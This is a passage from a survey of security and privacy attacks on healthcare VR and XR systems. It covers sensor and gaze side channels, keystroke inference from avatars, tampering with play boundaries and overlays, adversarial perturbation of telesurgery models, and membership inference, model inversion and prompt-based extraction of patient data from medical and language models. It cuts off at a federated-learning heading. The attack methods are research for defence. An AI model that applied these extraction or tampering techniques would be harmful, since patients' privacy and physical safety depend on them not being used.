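An attacker needs little access to read a headset's motion sensors. *When VR Meets BCI* (Ni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main toolkits for building VR apps do not restrict access to these sensors. It cites a study that found almost 42% of apps in the Quest store collecting motion-sensor data without a permission request. Zhang and colleagues confirmed with their own apps that no request was needed, and they built a website that asked permission to start an immersive session and then recorded the sensors without asking again. On a clinic's headset, the threat could therefore come from an app or web page unrelated to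 the treatment. A stranger in the same virtual room would probably find the attack harder, because the server may pass on positions only about 30 times a second.

### Eyes and face

Eye trackers record where a patient looks, how wide the pupils are and how often the patient blinks. Software can also calculate how long the gaze rests on each object and how quickly it jumps to the next. Ibragimov and colleagues found that 28 of the 62 attack papers used eye movement and the same number used hand movement. These counts include papers on every kind of inference.

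Eye-tracking data can be harder to interpret in patients. ICT&health reported on models that estimated mental workload from pupil size and blinking, and these were less accurate for people with chronic pain than for healthy participants. A company that tested a similar model only on healthy volunteers could miss such a gap. Pupils also widen in dim light, so a model can misclassify a darker scene as higher mental workload unless researchers control the brightness.

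Access to gaze data is usually more limited than access to motion data. Ni and colleagues state that most eye trackers have stricter controls, and that only 17% of VR apps use eye movements. These limits help protect patients from unrelated apps but not from the treatment app, which may need gaze data to work and will have permission to use it.

Facial movement has received the least attention, with only one of the 62 attack papers, although the technology is ready. *FRAME VR* (2026) describes a system that chooses film scenes according to the viewer's facial reactions. It runs on a Quest Pro with no connected computer, and one of its models was trained on 5,602 labelled events recorded from 45 headset wearers. Because the labels describe expressions rather than illnesses, retraining such a model to look for depression would require recordings from people with and without depression, and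 its accuracy would then need to be tested.

### Confusion and hesitation

Wen and Miller tried to detect people's mental states from head and hand movement alone. They had 24 students wear a headset and answer 30 two-choice questions each, some of them deliberately confusing. The students then watched their own recordings and marked when they had been reading, confused, hesitating, or ready to answer and waiting for the signal. "Confusion" here means not understanding a question, rather than the medical symptom of disorientation.

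Each student except the first also marked clips of the previous participant, with the questions hidden. This showed how well a human observer could do from movement alone. The researchers compared the observers with several models using the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where precision $P$ is the share of the model's detections that are correct and recall $R$ is the share of real cases it detects. The score runs from 0 to 1. Their best model overall was ResNet, a type of neural network. They tested it first on later recordings of people it had trained on, then on people it had never seen.

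| Label | Human observers | Model, familiar people | Model, new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitation | 0.543 | 0.659 | 0.383 |
| Confusion | 0.243 | 0.239 | 0.206 |
| Readiness | 0.099 | 0.156 | 0.125 |
| Reading | 0.839 | 0.651 | 0.515 |
| Average | 0.431 | 0.426 | 0.307 |

Wen and Miller describe the model as comparable to human observers, which is true of its average for familiar people. That average includes reading, which is an action rather than a mental state, and which observers had an advantage in recognizing because every clip began when the question appeared. Without reading, the averages are 0.295 for observers, 0.351 for the model with familiar people, and 0.238 for the model with new people. The model therefore did worse than observers with new people, which is the fairer comparison because the observers had no training on the person they were watching.

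The difference matters for a clinic, where a patient returns each week. After a few labelled sessions, a model might detect that patient's hesitation better than a stranger could. A company profiling new users would do worse. Neither result comes from patients, and the students were all between 20 and 28.

One of the study's accuracy figures is also misleading. A model was 91.6% accurate for readiness but never detected it. Readiness was absent from about 92% of the test data, so a model that always predicted its absence would score the same.

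### When most positive results are wrong

The same problem affects any detector for a rare illness. Let sensitivity $s$ be the share of ill people that the detector flags, specificity $c$ the share of healthy people that it correctly leaves alone, and $p$ the share of users who have the illness. The probability that a flagged person is ill is

$$P(\text{ill} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{sp}{sp + (1-c)(1-p)}.$$

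Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a consumer app runs it on 1,000 users, 2% of whom have the illness. It flags 18 of the 20 ill users, but also 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so only 18 of the 116 flags, or about 16%, are correct. If a specialist clinic uses the same detector on 1,000 patients, half of whom have the illness, it flags 450 people correctly and 50 wrongly, so 90% of the flags are correct.

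None of the disability or mental-state models above has been shown to perform that well in patients. A detector with 63% sensitivity and specificity, roughly the level of the Beat Saber model for mental conditions, would flag about 375 of the 1,000 app users, and about 13 of those flagged (3%) would have the condition.

Even the 90% figures might not carry over from one setting to the other. A model trained on patients with obvious symptoms may miss mild cases among app users. In a clinic, it may also confuse the illness with others that affect movement in similar ways, which a comparison with healthy volunteers would not reveal.

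### How a wrong inference does harm

A detector can be profitable even if most of the people it flags are healthy. In the consumer example, flagged users are nearly eight times as likely to be ill as the average user. Zhang and colleagues warn that medical insurers could use inferred vital signs to set prices. An insurer might profit from charging all 116 flagged users more, although 98 of them are healthy. Those healthy users could not correct the mistake if they did not know about the inference.

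In a clinic, a false positive can lead to needless tests and worry, or remain in the patient's record and influence the next doctor. A false negative can delay care if staff take the lack of a flag as a sign that the patient is well.

A wrong inference can also directly change the treatment. Wen and Miller suggest that software could simplify a task when it detects confusion or overload. A stroke survivor may reach slowly because his arm is weak, and a model trained on healthy students could mistake this for hesitation. If the software then made the exercise easier each time, he would get less of the practice he needs.

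## Spying on and tampering with an immersive session

A model can accidentally spoil an exercise by misreading a patient, and an attacker can do so deliberately by changing what the patient sees during the session. An attacker can also spy on the session through side channels, which are by-products that reveal something the designers did not intend. Examples include the facial vibrations that reveal a wearer's pulse and the movements people make while typing.

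### Typed text from an avatar's hands

Suppose a therapist in a shared virtual room types notes on a real keyboard. Her avatar copies her finger movements, and every other headset in the room displays them. In *Can Virtual Reality Protect Users from Keystroke Inference Attacks?*, Yang, Bhaskar and colleagues (2023) recovered text from such movements. Their attacker knows which language the victim is typing in, but not the keyboard's layout or position, and has no earlier recording of the victim.

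The software first finds the moments when a finger presses a key and works out which finger it was. It then groups the fingertip positions into 38 clusters, since presses of the same key land in roughly the same place. At this stage it knows the order in which the victim pressed the clusters, but not which letters they stand for. A hidden Markov model, a standard tool for decoding sequences, fills in the letters from English spelling patterns. For clusters $c_1, \dots, c_n$ it looks for the keys $k_1, \dots, k_n$ that maximise

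$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(k_t \mid k_{t-1})\,P(c_t \mid k_t),$$

where the first factor is how often one letter follows another and the second is how well the cluster fits the key. The more consistent guesses become training labels for a neural network, which learns this typist's movements and decodes the whole session again. A grammar checker corrects the result.

Fifteen people wearing a Meta Quest Pro each typed about 500 words, mostly from business emails. The attack recognised 86% to 98% of the keys for 13 of them. It did much worse on the other two, whose fingers the headset tracked poorly. These figures assume that the attacker has the hand positions exactly as the victim's headset recorded them. That normally requires access to the headset or the server, although some apps may send the same data to every participant. Yang and colleagues compared weaker positions in detail on one typist:

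| What the attacker has | Share of words wrong |
|---|---|
| Hand positions from the victim's headset | 14% |
| Hand positions as seen from the attacker's viewpoint | 18–24% |
| One screen recording of the avatar | 59–78% |
| Two screen recordings from different angles | 17–21% |

So a stranger with two accounts in the same room can do nearly as well as someone who has broken into the headset. The attack works less well on passwords, because it relies on ordinary spelling and its decoding stage cannot recognise number keys. A stroke survivor who types with one finger moves differently from these volunteers, which could make the text easier or harder to recover.

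Adding random noise to the hand positions weakened the attack but made the avatar look less natural. This may be unacceptable to a therapist judging a patient's grip or tremor through the avatar.

### Text from gaze

On Apple's Vision Pro headset, a user can type by looking at each key in turn. During a video call, the headset shows the other callers a "Persona", a lifelike avatar that reproduces the user's eye movements. *GAZEploit* (2024) used these movements to infer what people typed, in tests with 30 participants. The user's eyes settle on each key before selecting it, so an attacker only has to be on the call and record the Persona. MacRumors (2024) reports that the researchers found the right letters within five guesses 92% of the time for messages and 77% for passwords.

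The researchers reported this flaw in April 2024, and Apple fixed it in July with visionOS 1.3, which suspends the Persona whenever the virtual keyboard is open. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-40865* (2024), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists all earlier versions as vulnerable and rates the flaw as medium severity, at 5.3 out of 10. The fix is convincing because it removes the signal altogether, but it doesn't protect other makers' headsets, and an app that draws its own keyboard might not trigger it.

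*VRSafe* (2026) describes a virtual keyboard that protects passwords and flags logins that use a password inferred from the user's movements. It does not yet cover text that an attacker reads from an avatar. The keyboard may also confuse people. Three of the study's recordings were unusable because the participant mistook its "ghost characters" for a bug and gave up, which suggests that patients with memory or attention problems might struggle with it.

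### Which scene the patient is watching

Encryption hides the content of a video stream but not how much data arrives each second. A busy scene usually needs more data than a still one, so each 360-degree video leaves a rough pattern in the traffic. An attacker on the same Wi-Fi network could play every title in a therapy library, record the patterns and train a classifier to recognize which video a patient is watching. Yang and colleagues describe an older attack of this type, in which the number and timing of encrypted packets revealed the length of a password and clues to its content.

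Head movement could also reveal which video someone is watching, because viewers tend to turn towards the same events. An app that can read the motion sensors could use a recording of these movements to identify the video rather than the viewer.

A scene's title alone can be sensitive, because a view from a tall building suggests a fear of heights and a combat scene suggests post-traumatic stress. A clinic's small library also makes the scene easier to guess. But many video players load extra detail only for the part of the scene the viewer is facing, so the same video produces different traffic for different patients. It is still unknown how accurately either method would identify a therapy scene. A clinic can avoid the traffic problem by downloading scenes before the session.

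### Steering the body

Unlike spying, tampering with a session can physically move the patient. Room-scale headsets show a virtual boundary when the wearer gets close to a real wall. Casey, Baggili and Yarramreddy (2019), in *Immersive Virtual Reality Attacks and the Human Joystick*, found that the SteamVR software behind two popular headsets stored this boundary in a plain text file and did not check it for changes. Any program running on the victim's computer could enlarge or hide the boundary, and the change took effect mid-game without any visible sign.

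They then tested whether they could walk people across a room. With the boundary switched off, they shifted the virtual scene by one centimetre a second while volunteers played. A player who wants to stay near a virtual target has to follow it, so after $t$ seconds at speed $v$ the body has moved

$$d = vt = 0.01 \times 190 = 1.9 \text{ metres},$$

which takes just over three minutes. Of 64 players, 56 reached the chosen spot without noticing. The type of game mattered a great deal. In four games that rewarded players for standing in a particular place, the attack succeeded with 51 of 54. In a shooting game that could be played from anywhere, it succeeded with 5 of 10.

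Rehabilitation exercises are more like the first four games, because the patient has to reach for a cup or step towards a mark. The attack would probably work on standing patients, then, but hardly at all on seated ones. The attacker must also control the computer that runs the headset. The tests used headsets connected to a PC, so the same file flaw may not exist on the standalone models that clinics now hand out.

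Casey and colleagues could also make the wearer feel seasick by moving the scene in other ways. To their surprise, slow, smooth swaying upset balance faster than violent shaking. They also placed an image one metre in front of the wearer's eyes and kept it there until the wearer restarted the app. They checked that these attacks worked technically but did not try them on participants. Some platforms use a model to detect motion sickness, but an attacker may be able to fool that too.

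### False objects and fake rooms

Mixed reality gives the attacker other options, because the user expects to see real and virtual things side by side. In *Is It Real?*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested four deceptions on 26 people wearing a Vision Pro. In their scenario, the attacker controls an app the user already trusts, for example through a corrupted software library. The app must know the room's layout and be able to draw in it, but it does not need the camera images.

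In one task, virtual flowers made a waste bin look like a flower pot, and 22 people gave up trying to throw away their rubbish. In another, 22 people reached for virtual copies of toy blocks, thinking they were real, which started an advertisement. False logos and patterns influenced how 22 or 23 people chose between identical products. That result is the least surprising, since the fake decoration was almost the only visible difference between the products.

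The fourth deception placed virtual obstacles along a walking route, and 23 people walked around at least one of them. Only three believed the obstacles were real. The others knew they were virtual, but some explained that a virtual box might hide something solid. This is a problem for any defence that relies on labelling virtual objects, because people may react to them anyway. Participants first blamed the odd events on bugs or the design of the experiment, and none initially attributed them to an attack.

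An attacker can also replace the whole environment. In *Inception Attacks* (2024), a malicious app shows a copy of the headset's home screen, from which the victim opens what look like ordinary apps. The attacker can then read or change what passes between the victim and other people. The attack deceived 26 of 27 participants, including people who used VR every day. A patient in such a copy might think he was talking privately to his therapist while someone else altered the conversation.

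An attacker can do harm just by delaying what users see. *CAESAR* (2026), which describes a platform for testing attacks on teams in mixed reality, found that delaying the display changed how people behaved and performed in a search-and-rescue task.

### Why patients could be hurt more

The volunteers in these studies were safer than most patients would be. Casey and colleagues stopped players who got too close to a wall. Wang and colleagues cleared the walking area and had an experimenter accompany each participant, whereas a patient exercising at home may have nobody in the room. They also excluded anyone with a history of severe motion sickness or sensitivity to light, and their participants were between 20 and 38.

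A virtual wall that appears too late may bruise a healthy player's hand, but a frail patient could fall and break a hip, and a stroke survivor may be unable to catch himself with his weak arm. Induced swaying is more dangerous for someone with poor balance. Lake and colleagues warn that moved boundaries could cause falls and that overlays could show triggering content.

Tampering matters most in treatment for phobias and trauma. In exposure therapy for a fear of heights, an attacker could raise a virtual balcony by twenty floors, forcing the patient to skip several steps of the treatment at once. The therapist might not notice the tampering, because some distress is normal in these sessions. The patient might conclude that the treatment had failed and stop coming.

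Patients also have more reason than gamers to obey a strange instruction, because they have been told that following the program is how they will get better.

### False guidance in surgery

Tampering with a surgeon's augmented-reality headset puts the patient at risk. An attacker could shift the overlay or cover something the surgeon needs to see. In the waste-bin task, 11 people recognised the flowers as virtual but assumed the whole flower pot was fake, so they never looked for the bin underneath. A surgeon knows the anatomy far better than those volunteers knew the desk, but relies on the overlay for the parts that are out of sight.

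Qayyum, Bilal and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Revitalize Interventional Healthcare with AI-XR Surgical Metaverses?*, demonstrated an attack in a VR program for planning heart-valve repair. The surgeon marks three small cuts on a virtual patient, between ribs 3 and 4, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. The attack moves the virtual body slightly during the marking, so the last two cuts end up between ribs 5 and 6 and between ribs 7 and 8. From there the instruments cannot reach the heart properly. Qayyum and colleagues report no trial with surgeons, so it is unknown how many would notice the shift.

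That attack changes the scene without altering the AI. Chang, Liu and colleagues state in *The Anatomy of Healthcare AI Security and Privacy Research* that nobody had attacked AI for surgical guidance or surgical robots. This is out of date for robots. In June 2026, Jin, Chen and colleagues published *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, which reports 620 trials on a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. The robot removed foam "tissue" and stitched artificial wounds, with a learned model choosing each movement from a camera image and the position of the arm. Slight changes to the video cut the success rate by 61% on average, while random noise of similar visibility had little effect. The statement may still hold for AI that produces a surgeon's overlay.

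The robot study assumes a powerful attacker who, among other things, has the model's internal weights and can alter the video on its way to the robot. No hospital uses these models on patients yet, and they failed 30% to 50% of stitching attempts even without an attack. The result on human supervision is more worrying. Nine students watched recordings and pressed a key when something looked wrong. They took 1.8 to 6.3 seconds on average, depending on the attack, and the gripper strayed by an average of 12 to 43 millimetres. The students had been told to expect trouble, unlike a surgeon in a routine operation.

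### Fixes

Encryption that also verifies the sender would stop an outsider from altering video or commands on the network. Jin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers intercepted a surgeon's commands because the protocol lacked such a check. Qamar, Tahir and colleagues (2025), in *A defensive model and implementation baseline for the metaverse and extended reality systems*, recommend end-to-end encryption against intruders in virtual rooms. But encryption can't hide an avatar's hands from a participant who is entitled to see them, protect a session once the attacker controls an app or the computer, or prevent delays.

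App permissions could limit what a malicious app can reach, if they are specific enough. Casey and colleagues found that one headset's software blocked programs from outside its own store by default, but users had to lift the block to run SteamVR. The system then flagged only the false image. The boundary and steering attacks went unnoticed because they drew nothing on the screen. Wang and colleagues propose that headsets label the origin of virtual objects and restrict which objects can respond to touch, but they have not tested either idea. The second looks more promising because it would have stopped the fake blocks from starting advertisements whether or not the user spotted them.

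An integrity check would protect the boundary file from tampering. The headset would compute a code from the boundary data and a secret key, and refuse to start if the code no longer matched. But Casey and colleagues could also change the boundary through the software's own commands, so the headset would have to restrict those as well.

Other work aims to detect tampering as it happens. *Real-Time Visual Obstruction Detection in Surgical Augmented Reality* (2026) covers the detection of blocked views during operations. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) covers the detection of altered commands and sensor readings in a research robot. Part of the motivation is that a fully autonomous robot would have no surgeon to notice tampering that the monitoring system missed.

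Jin and colleagues tested two defences on the foam-removal task, with ten trials per condition. Compressing the images raised success from 60% to 80% against a fixed disturbance, and from 0% to 30% against one recomputed for every frame. Compression did not help against an attack that imitated changes in lighting. Training the model on attacked images was worse, because it reduced success without any attack from 90% to 30%.

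Measured results like these are uncommon. Anjum and Mahmud found that more than 70% of the countermeasures they reviewed had no standardised risk evaluation. For now, a clinic can probably reduce the physical danger most by seating patients where the exercise allows it, installing only the treatment app, and having someone nearby who can take the headset off.

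## What a trained medical model reveals about its patients

Recordings of a patient's headset sessions may later help train the model that sets other patients' exercises. A clinic can share such a model, or a company can sell access to it, without handing over patient records, but attackers can still try to extract information about patients from it. In membership inference, they work out whether the training data included a particular person. In model inversion, they use the model to estimate a sensitive trait or to construct a typical input for one of its classes. They can also prompt some models to reproduce parts of the training records. Most tests of these attacks have used hospital records, scans or photographs of faces, and the results may not hold for headset recordings.

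### Why models retain training data

Like the recognition and health models, medical models usually learn by reducing a loss. For one record $x$ with correct answer $y$, the loss is $\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x)$. The model can reduce it by picking up patterns that hold for most patients or by storing details of individual records. A model that relies too much on stored details overfits, meaning it does well on the training records and badly on new ones.

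In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) measured how much models memorised from electronic health records (EHRs) in MIMIC-IV, a public research database without patients' names. Before training, they added a random label, A or B, to the end of each record, which a model could predict only by memorising it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a model trained on 228,508 patients scored 0.549 for those patients, and a model deliberately overfitted to 1,000 patients scored 1.000. Both scored about 0.5 for patients outside the training data.

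XR datasets are usually far smaller than either of these. Cui's trial of the hand frame had 24 patients, and a model trained on so few could easily overfit, although a careful developer would stop training before the extreme overfitting that Stibbe and colleagues produced on purpose.

Stopping training early reduces memorisation but does not prevent it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, trained a language model on hospital notes and tested it after each pass through the data. By the third or fourth pass, the model was copying substantially more from the notes. The loss on unseen notes kept falling until the seventh pass, when diagnostic accuracy also peaked. A hospital that chose the most accurate version would therefore be using a model that had already memorised some patients' notes.

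Models memorise rare cases more easily. If only one patient in the training data has a particular diagnosis, everything the model learns about that diagnosis comes from that patient. Models also memorise repeated data more easily, although much of it is harmless. Li, Qian and colleagues examined 400 passages that a medical language model had copied from clinical guidelines, and 192 of them were identical disclaimers. The repeated data from an XR platform could be more personal, since a patient who attends every week contributes many recordings of the same arm.

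### Was this person in the training data?

An attacker who already has someone's record can check the model's loss on it. A low loss proves little by itself, because some patients are easy to predict. The attacker therefore compares it with the loss expected from a model trained without the record:

$$A(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta'}\big[\ell(\theta'; x, y)\big] - \ell(\theta; x, y),$$

where $\theta'$ stands for models whose training data left the record out. The attacker can estimate the first term by training "shadow models" on similar data. A large positive $A(x)$ suggests that the person was in the training data.

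Suppose the model gives 90% probability to the correct diagnosis of a patient with an unusual record, while shadow models give it 30%. The losses are 0.11 and 1.20, so $A(x)$ is about 1.1. For a more typical patient, the probabilities might be 95% and 94%, so $A(x)$ is only 0.01. The unusual patient is much more likely to have been in the training data, even though the typical patient has the lower loss.

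How much membership in a model's training data reveals about a patient depends on who else is in the data. If a company trained a model only on people in a VR programme for combat trauma, anyone in the training data almost certainly had that diagnosis, but if a general hospital trained a model on all its patients, membership reveals only that someone received treatment there. The attacker must also have a suitable record to test. A former physiotherapist might have a patient's movement recordings without knowing that the patient was in treatment for trauma.

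Average accuracy is a poor way to judge such an attack. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training data. One attack detects 60 of these members but also flags 40% of everyone else, or 3,960 people, so only about 1.5% of its flags are correct. A second attack detects only one member but wrongly flags just one in 100,000 non-members, or 0.1 people on average, so about nine in ten of its flags are correct. Yet in a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, the first attack is 60% accurate and the second only 50.5%, barely better than guessing. Researchers should therefore report how many members an attack detects at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

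*A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (Kumar and Mehta, 2017) reports that Shokri and colleagues attacked models they had trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services and found the models vulnerable. One of the datasets came from hospital discharges. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) found much less vulnerability in EHRMamba2, a larger medical model trained on MIMIC-IV. The study gave the model up to 1,024 entries from each record and examined the entries it rated least likely, because unexpectedly high probabilities for those would suggest memorisation. In a comparison using 10,000 records, those used in training scored slightly higher than those that were not, but the difference was not statistically significant. This result is an average, so a few patients could still be exposed.

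Studies of privacy attacks often give the attacker advantages that a real one might lack. Chang and colleagues surveyed 109 studies of healthcare AI security and found that privacy attacks commonly assume an attacker who knows the model's design and has similar data. A rival company or research partner might have both, but a stranger in a group exercise class would not.

### Working backwards to a patient's genes

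Doctors adjust the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, partly according to the patient's genes. In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues showed how to run a dosing model in reverse. Their attacker could query the model and had some demographic information about a patient, and used these to predict the patient's genetic markers, as Kumar and Mehta describe. The attacker tries each possible genotype $g$ and picks the one that best combines how common it is with how well it explains the patient's dose $y$, given the known traits $x_{\text{known}}$:

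$$\hat{g} = \arg\max_g \; P(g)\, P(y \mid g, x_{\text{known}}).$$

The first factor is the prior probability. The second is the likelihood, which the attacker estimates by entering each genotype into the model and comparing the predicted dose with the real one. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Genotype | Prior probability | Likelihood of the dose | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
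| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

The attacker picks B, although A is more common and C explains the dose better. Dividing 0.12 by the sum of the products gives B a probability of 52%. Without the model, the best guess would have been A, at 50%.

The method works when the hidden trait has only a few possible values, because the attacker has to try them all. Fredrikson and colleagues found that differential privacy could stop the attack but might also make the recommended doses less safe.

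### What the model adds

Even a correct guess may not be a leak from the training data. The link between genes and warfarin dose is a medical fact, so an attacker with published statistics could make a similar guess. The attack can also work on people who never contributed data. Researchers need to try the same attack on people outside the training data to find out what a model reveals about its own patients. They also need to compare the attack's accuracy with that of guesses from population statistics to find out whether the model helps the attacker at all.

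Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Inference Attack Models for Deep Learning on Medical Data*, ran a similar attack on neural networks that predict heart disease. Their attacker knew everything in a patient's record except one item, such as whether the patient smoked. The attack became less accurate when they randomly changed some of the model's answers, so those answers had evidently helped the attacker. It is harder to tell how much they helped, because an attacker who always guessed "non-smoker" might also be right most of the time.

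In an XR clinic, someone who sees a stroke patient's difficulty settings and knows how the software chooses them could estimate how weak his arm is. But anyone who can watch his avatar might reach the same conclusion without the model.

### Rebuilding a face or a scan

In a later study, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart used the confidence scores that many models return with their answers. To reconstruct a face, an attacker starts with a blank or random image and keeps changing it to raise the model's confidence that it shows a particular person. This amounts to looking for

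$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x P_\theta(c \mid x),$$

where $c$ is the person's name. Kumar and Mehta reproduce one of the results, a blurred but recognisable face. The attacker had only the name and access to a face-recognition service.

On complex models, early versions of this attack could not recover detailed images. Newer ones use a generator $G$, a network trained on public photographs that turns a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic image. The attacker then searches only among images the generator can produce:

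$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_z P_\theta(c \mid G(z)).$$

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks* (2023) describes several model inversion attacks that need only the model's confidence scores, and one that needs only its final answer. Hiding the scores may therefore not be enough. Limiting queries could help more, because existing black-box attacks need an impractical number of them, according to *From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

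A realistic picture can make an attacker seem to have learned more than they did, because the generator fills in missing details from public photographs. *Exploring Model Inversion Attacks in the Black-box Setting* (2023) points out that there is no scientific consensus on when an inversion attack counts as effective. *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, by Li, Bai and colleagues, distinguishes a person's general appearance across many training images from the private content of a single image.

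Model inversion, which reconstructs a typical input for one of a model's classes, reveals more about a patient when the class contains only that patient. A model that diagnoses tumours groups many patients into each class, so inversion is more likely to produce a typical tumour than any one patient's scan. A model that recognises patients by their movement can have one class per patient, much as face recognition has one per person. An attacker might be able to construct a typical movement for a named patient and use it to look for that patient in other recordings.

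Wu and colleagues did reconstruct individual mammograms, but from data in transit rather than from the training set. They split a neural network between two hospitals, so that the first ran the early layers and sent the intermediate result $v = f(x)$ to the second. An attacker who could run similar images through the early layers trained another network $g$ to reverse them, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert g(f(x_i)) - x_i \rVert^2.$$

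The attacker then applied $g$ to a patient's intercepted result. The average similarity score was at least 0.984, where 1 means identical, even after six convolutional layers. Details inside the breast were still clear. The large dark areas in every mammogram may have raised the scores. Some XR systems could have a similar weakness if the headset runs part of a model and sends the intermediate result to a server. Sending that result instead of the camera image or gaze recording would then not keep the original private.

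### Prompting a health-record model

A health-record foundation model treats a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests, and predicts what comes next. An attacker who has the beginning of a patient's history could use the model to continue it, hoping that a sensitive diagnosis appears.

Tonekaboni and colleagues tried this with EHRMamba2 by prompting it with a patient's age, or with the first 10, 20 or 50 codes in the record, after removing any codes that directly named the condition. They generated many continuations per patient and flagged the patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of them.

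| Sensitive diagnosis | Patients who had it | Flagged from age alone | Flagged from 50 codes | Correct flags, 50 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 4.7% | 0 | 23 | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 6.7% | 0 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental health condition | 6.0% | 0 | 202 | 72% |

The flags were much more accurate than chance, but they missed most of the people with each diagnosis. With 50 codes, they found 11% of patients with a mental health condition and 2% of those with an infectious disease.

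A correct flag can also come from sound medical reasoning. For one patient, the model predicted HIV after a test showed a very low count of one type of immune cell, as is common in people with HIV. Another case is harder to explain, in which the prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls and a short emergency visit, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations.

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested for memorisation by changing the patient's age and rerunning the prompts. If a prediction depends on one exact age, the model has probably stored something about an individual. In the two examples shown in detail, predictions stayed similar for people of similar ages, which suggests the model learned a general pattern. They also prompted the model with diagnoses that appeared only once in the training data. Two of these diagnoses, sedative dependence and a mild manic episode,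 produced worrying results, but both already point to substance abuse or mental illness.

Stibbe and colleagues compared training patients more directly with patients outside the training data. They chose 300 from each group, all with a depression diagnosis, and prompted their model with just enough of each patient's history to distinguish it from every training record. They generated 20 continuations per patient. In the version of the model with the lowest loss on unseen records, depression appeared in 16.4% of continuations for training patients and 16.8% for the others. It also appeared in 11.0% of continuations for training patients without the diagnosis. Counting each appearance as a leak would have given hundreds of leaks, even though being in the training data made no measurable difference.

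Another test measured how well the model could fill in a later stretch of each record. With 320 to 400 entries as a prompt, it did only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better for training patients than for others. Together with the random labels, this suggests that the model stored a little about its training patients, but not enough for these attacks to recover a particular person's history. The depression test could still have missed something, because its prompts were short and the diagnosis sometimes came much later in the record.

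### Copying from clinical notes

Free text is riskier. Li, Qian and colleagues trained Llama-3-Instruct-8B, a general language model, on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health to diagnose diseases. They gave it the beginning of each note and checked whether its output contained at least 30 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) from the rest of that note.

| Length of prompt | Matches before training on the notes | Matches after |
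|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 200 tokens | 0.69% | 17.26% |
| 500 tokens | 7.24% | 28.17% |

The matches before training are a useful baseline because hospital notes contain so much standard wording that a model can reproduce some of it without having seen the note. Training on the notes raised the match rate by about 21 percentage points for the longest prompts. To get that result, an attacker would need to already have a substantial part of the patient's note.

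The trained model also reproduced 3,192 identifiers across 10,000 outputs. The researchers had deliberately left these in the notes to see how many the model would reproduce. About 69% were dates or ages, 28% were names and the rest were locations. The names could belong to staff as well as patients, and the paper's made-up example is a doctor who signed a report. There is no count from the untrained model for comparison, so the total may include ages the model guessed correctly.

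The researchers then read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original notes and found 128 more items they considered potentially sensitive. Of these, 23 gave only the patient's gender. Others were more private, including 19 references to substance use or similar histories and two to family trauma. Because the researchers had picked outputs that resembled the notes, these counts do not measure how often an ordinary output would expose a patient. Even so, removing names would leave private details like these in the output.

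Further training does not reliably erase what a model has memorised. In another test, Li, Qian and colleagues compared a medical language model before and after they trained it on exam questions. Of the clinical-guideline passages that either version copied when given 500-token prompts, 87% were copied by both.

These rates do not apply to medical image generators, which produce synthetic scans rather than text. One way to test a generator is to measure how close each synthetic scan is to the nearest real scan in the training data and to the nearest real scan not used in training. Synthetic scans that are much closer to the training scans than to the unused ones may be near-copies. But a copied scan harms a patient only if someone can link it to them or learn something new from it.

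### Models trained on XR data

Language models could bring the same problem into immersive therapy. Alkaeed, Qayyum and Qadir (2023), in *Privacy Preservation in Artificial Intelligence and Extended Reality (AI-XR) Metaverses*, suggest using ChatGPT as a virtual assistant there, and describe how developers can adapt a large model to a new task with a small labelled dataset. A clinic that adapted an assistant to its own therapy notes would be in much the same position as Li, Qian and colleagues, probably with fewer patients. Cui's model, which scores a patient's exercise, is less exposed because it returns a single number, and that gives an attacker far less information than a paragraph of text.

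*Inferring Private Data from AI Models in Metaverse* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a black-box inversion attack on metaverse models. *Privacy of the Metaverse* (Sandeepa, Wang and Liyanage, 2023) simulates a membership attack on a headset that reads facial expressions. The attack was meant to find which of many models had been trained on a target's data, so that the attacker could reconstruct the images from that model's training updates.

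Sandeepa and colleagues used a public set of small black-and-white face images, not recordings from a headset. They trained ten shadow models and used the outputs to teach a classifier to distinguish images that were in a model's training data from images that were not. The attack worked better when the target model was trained on only a few images at a time, and when training made more passes over the data. A headset that updates its model from one user's face could meet both conditions.

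However, the simulation made the attack easier than it would be in practice. The shadow models were trained on altered copies of the original data, which a real attacker would not have. The researchers also rotated the original image to stand in for a different photograph of the target. A rotated copy keeps the same expression, lighting and background, so it is much easier to match than a new photograph.

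It is unclear whether anyone has tried these attacks on a model trained with XR patients' data. A research group with recordings from a rehabilitation trial could easily run a first test by training a scoring model on half the patients and comparing its errors on those patients with its errors on the rest.

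## Patient data recovered from federated learning

One clinic may treat too few XR patients to train a good model, and privacy law may stop it from pooling their records with another clinic's. Federated learning lets clinics train a model together while each keeps its own records and shares only the changes that training makes to the model. But those changes depend on the records, so whoever runs the server that receives them can sometimes reconstruct patients' records from the changes. This attack is called gradient inversion.

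### One round of training

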